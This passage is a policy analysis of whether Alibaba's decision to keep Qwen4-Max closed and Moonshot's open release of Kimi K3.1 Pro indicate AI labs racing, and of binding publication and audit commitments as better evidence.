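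Withholding only the weights is weak evidence of racing, because a lab might do it whether or not it is racing. Withholding the method as well would be stronger evidence. Alibaba published the main ideas behind Qwen4-Max's design in August and withheld the trained model in November, which looks more like protecting a product than hiding a discovery.

A binding promise would be better evidence that a lab is not racing than any single release. For example, a lab could agree to publish every model within a year of first using it internally and to let an outside auditor check its computing records. In the terms of the CSET brief, the promise would tie the lab's hands and the audits would impose costs for years. A racing lab would lose a lot by keeping such an agreement just when its models became most valuable. No Chinese or American developer has offered one.

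In November 2026, Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed, while Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro as an open model. These choices are poor evidence of whether labs become secretive when they lead, because neither company was clearly ahead of the US labs and so neither had a leader's reason for secrecy. Kimi K3.1 Pro also did much better than Qwen4-Max on a test of command-line work, so if approaching the frontier had made these labs secretive, Moonshot should have been the one to close its model.

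Alibaba also has its own data centres, while Moonshot needs other companies to host its models. This could explain both decisions even if the two labs have the same aims. Moonshot withheld a version with stronger hacking skills and gave safety as the reason, but a racing lab might have given the same reason.

Alibaba's decision probably does not reflect a change of aims, since the company was already aiming for AGI when it released Qwen3.8-Max's weights three months earlier. The decision more likely reflects something that changed between August and November, such as prices, competition or the new export rules, than a sudden wish to be first.
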